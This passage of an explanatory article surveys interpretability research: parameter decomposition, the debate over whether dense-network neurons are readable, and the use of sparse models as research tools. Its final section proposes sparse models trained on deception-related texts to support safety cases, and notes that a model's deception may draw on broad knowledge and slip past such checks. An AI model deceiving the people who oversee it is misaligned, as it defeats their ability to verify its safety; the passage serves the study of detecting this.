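where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training keeps the output close to the original and pushes the importances down, so a piece gets a low importance only if the network can do without it.

This work began with toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Bushnaq and colleagues applied a later form, which includes the adversarial ablation described earlier, to a small language model. The method accounts for the network's own weights, which sparse autoencoders don't attempt to do. But an analyst still has to find out what each piece does and which pieces work together. The circuit for predicting "her", for example, has 150 pieces to interpret.

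### Are dense networks already readable?

All these methods assume that a dense network's own neurons are poor units of analysis. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who helped popularise that view, argued in October 2026 that it is mostly wrong. He says researchers misread the classic examples because their tools were weak and some early networks had design faults. When he first studied the image classifier InceptionV1, he found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable in a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

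Cammarata's best-known case is the cat and car neuron, which he now describes as a detector of V-shaped outlines. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new description is more than a vague label for cats and cars because it predicts which other pictures should activate the neuron. Cammarata thinks neurons often come to respond to such a range of inputs by growing offshoots during training. For example, one language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

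His main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. To see what a pole is, consider how a neuron works in most current language models. It multiplies two numbers computed from its input *x*:

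$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and *g* and *u* are two sets of incoming weights. Because $u \cdot x$ can be negative, the activation can have either sign, and each sign is one pole. The neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look better. A neuron that responds to chemistry when positive and to football when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both are clean in only 81 per cent of neurons.

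The newsletter thezvi points out that the 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in GPT-2 XL in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. Cammarata now judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. That is still a large increase, but better tools and a looser standard could both contribute to it.

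Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* helps explain how this disagreement can arise. Researchers variously call a unit monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role or can't be split further, and the same unit can meet one of these standards and fail another. The "do it yourself" neuron, for example, has a history that is easy to describe, but it first detected the string "iy", which does not occur in that phrase.

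Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that an analyst may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron for pointed objects could also contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and no description of either neuron alone would reveal this.

Two technical studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They group the different things a neuron does into "modes" and test descriptions partly by using them to predict activations. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, since The Information's *The Controversial AI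 Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme, provides more independent support. It looks at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters responds to two prompts that look unrelated, one about who wrote one of the Gospels and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but it promotes the word "John" in both. A neuron that contributed one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would still do well on this measure, because the measure only counts concepts contributed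 at the same time.

### Readable neurons and small circuits

Even if every neuron had a short description, a task could still depend on thousands of them. Suppose 300 neurons in one layer and 300 in a later layer all contribute to an answer. An analyst could read 600 descriptions, but the residual stream gives every neuron in the earlier layer a direct path to every neuron in the later one, which makes 90,000 connections. The analyst can't tell from the descriptions alone which of these connections matter, and the descriptions don't cover attention.

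A neuron can also be readable without explaining how the network recognises an object. If the cat and car neuron detects V shapes, its activation alone isn't enough for later layers to distinguish a cat from a car. The network has to combine it with other neurons, so the circuit for recognising cats includes those as well. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata's view that a neuron is less about what it detects than what it does to the information flowing through the network. On that view, describing neurons one at a time can't fully explain the network.

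Shone and Dunlap, for example, found that facts were spread widely. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could interpret them.

Some circuits in dense models may nevertheless be fairly small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance, and found small groups behind grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. It claims this only for "at least some behaviors". These results weaken the case for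 using 100 times more compute to train a sparse model. They don't show that such groups have as few internal connections as Gao and colleagues' circuits, where sparse training reduced the edges as well as the nodes.

### Uses below the frontier

Sparse models could be worth building if people used them to study networks instead of deploying them. Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of interpretable models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They hope that sparse and dense models of all sizes share recurring patterns of connections, so that analysts could learn a pattern in a small sparse model and then look for it in a large dense one. OpenAI describes the same aim but warns that the approach is not guaranteed to extend to more capable systems.

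The evidence for shared patterns is indirect. Sparse and dense models do poorly on the same tokens, and both fail to close long nested lists, but different computations could produce the same errors. The series would also be expensive, because a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense one. Even a sparse GPT-3 would cost roughly what companies spend on much stronger models, so this plan depends on the improvements in software.

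Gao and colleagues also propose explaining only part of a frontier model's behaviour. Researchers could train a sparse model, connected to the dense one by bridges, on a narrow set of texts involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. The sparse model would have to match the dense one only on those texts, which should take far less computation than matching it everywhere. The result might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

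A narrow set of texts may still require a complex computation. To deceive someone, a model may need to draw on much of what it knows about people and the world, and a small sparse model might not have room for that knowledge. The sparse model would also be reliable only for the kinds of deception in its training texts, but a safety case has to cover kinds the researchers didn't think to include.
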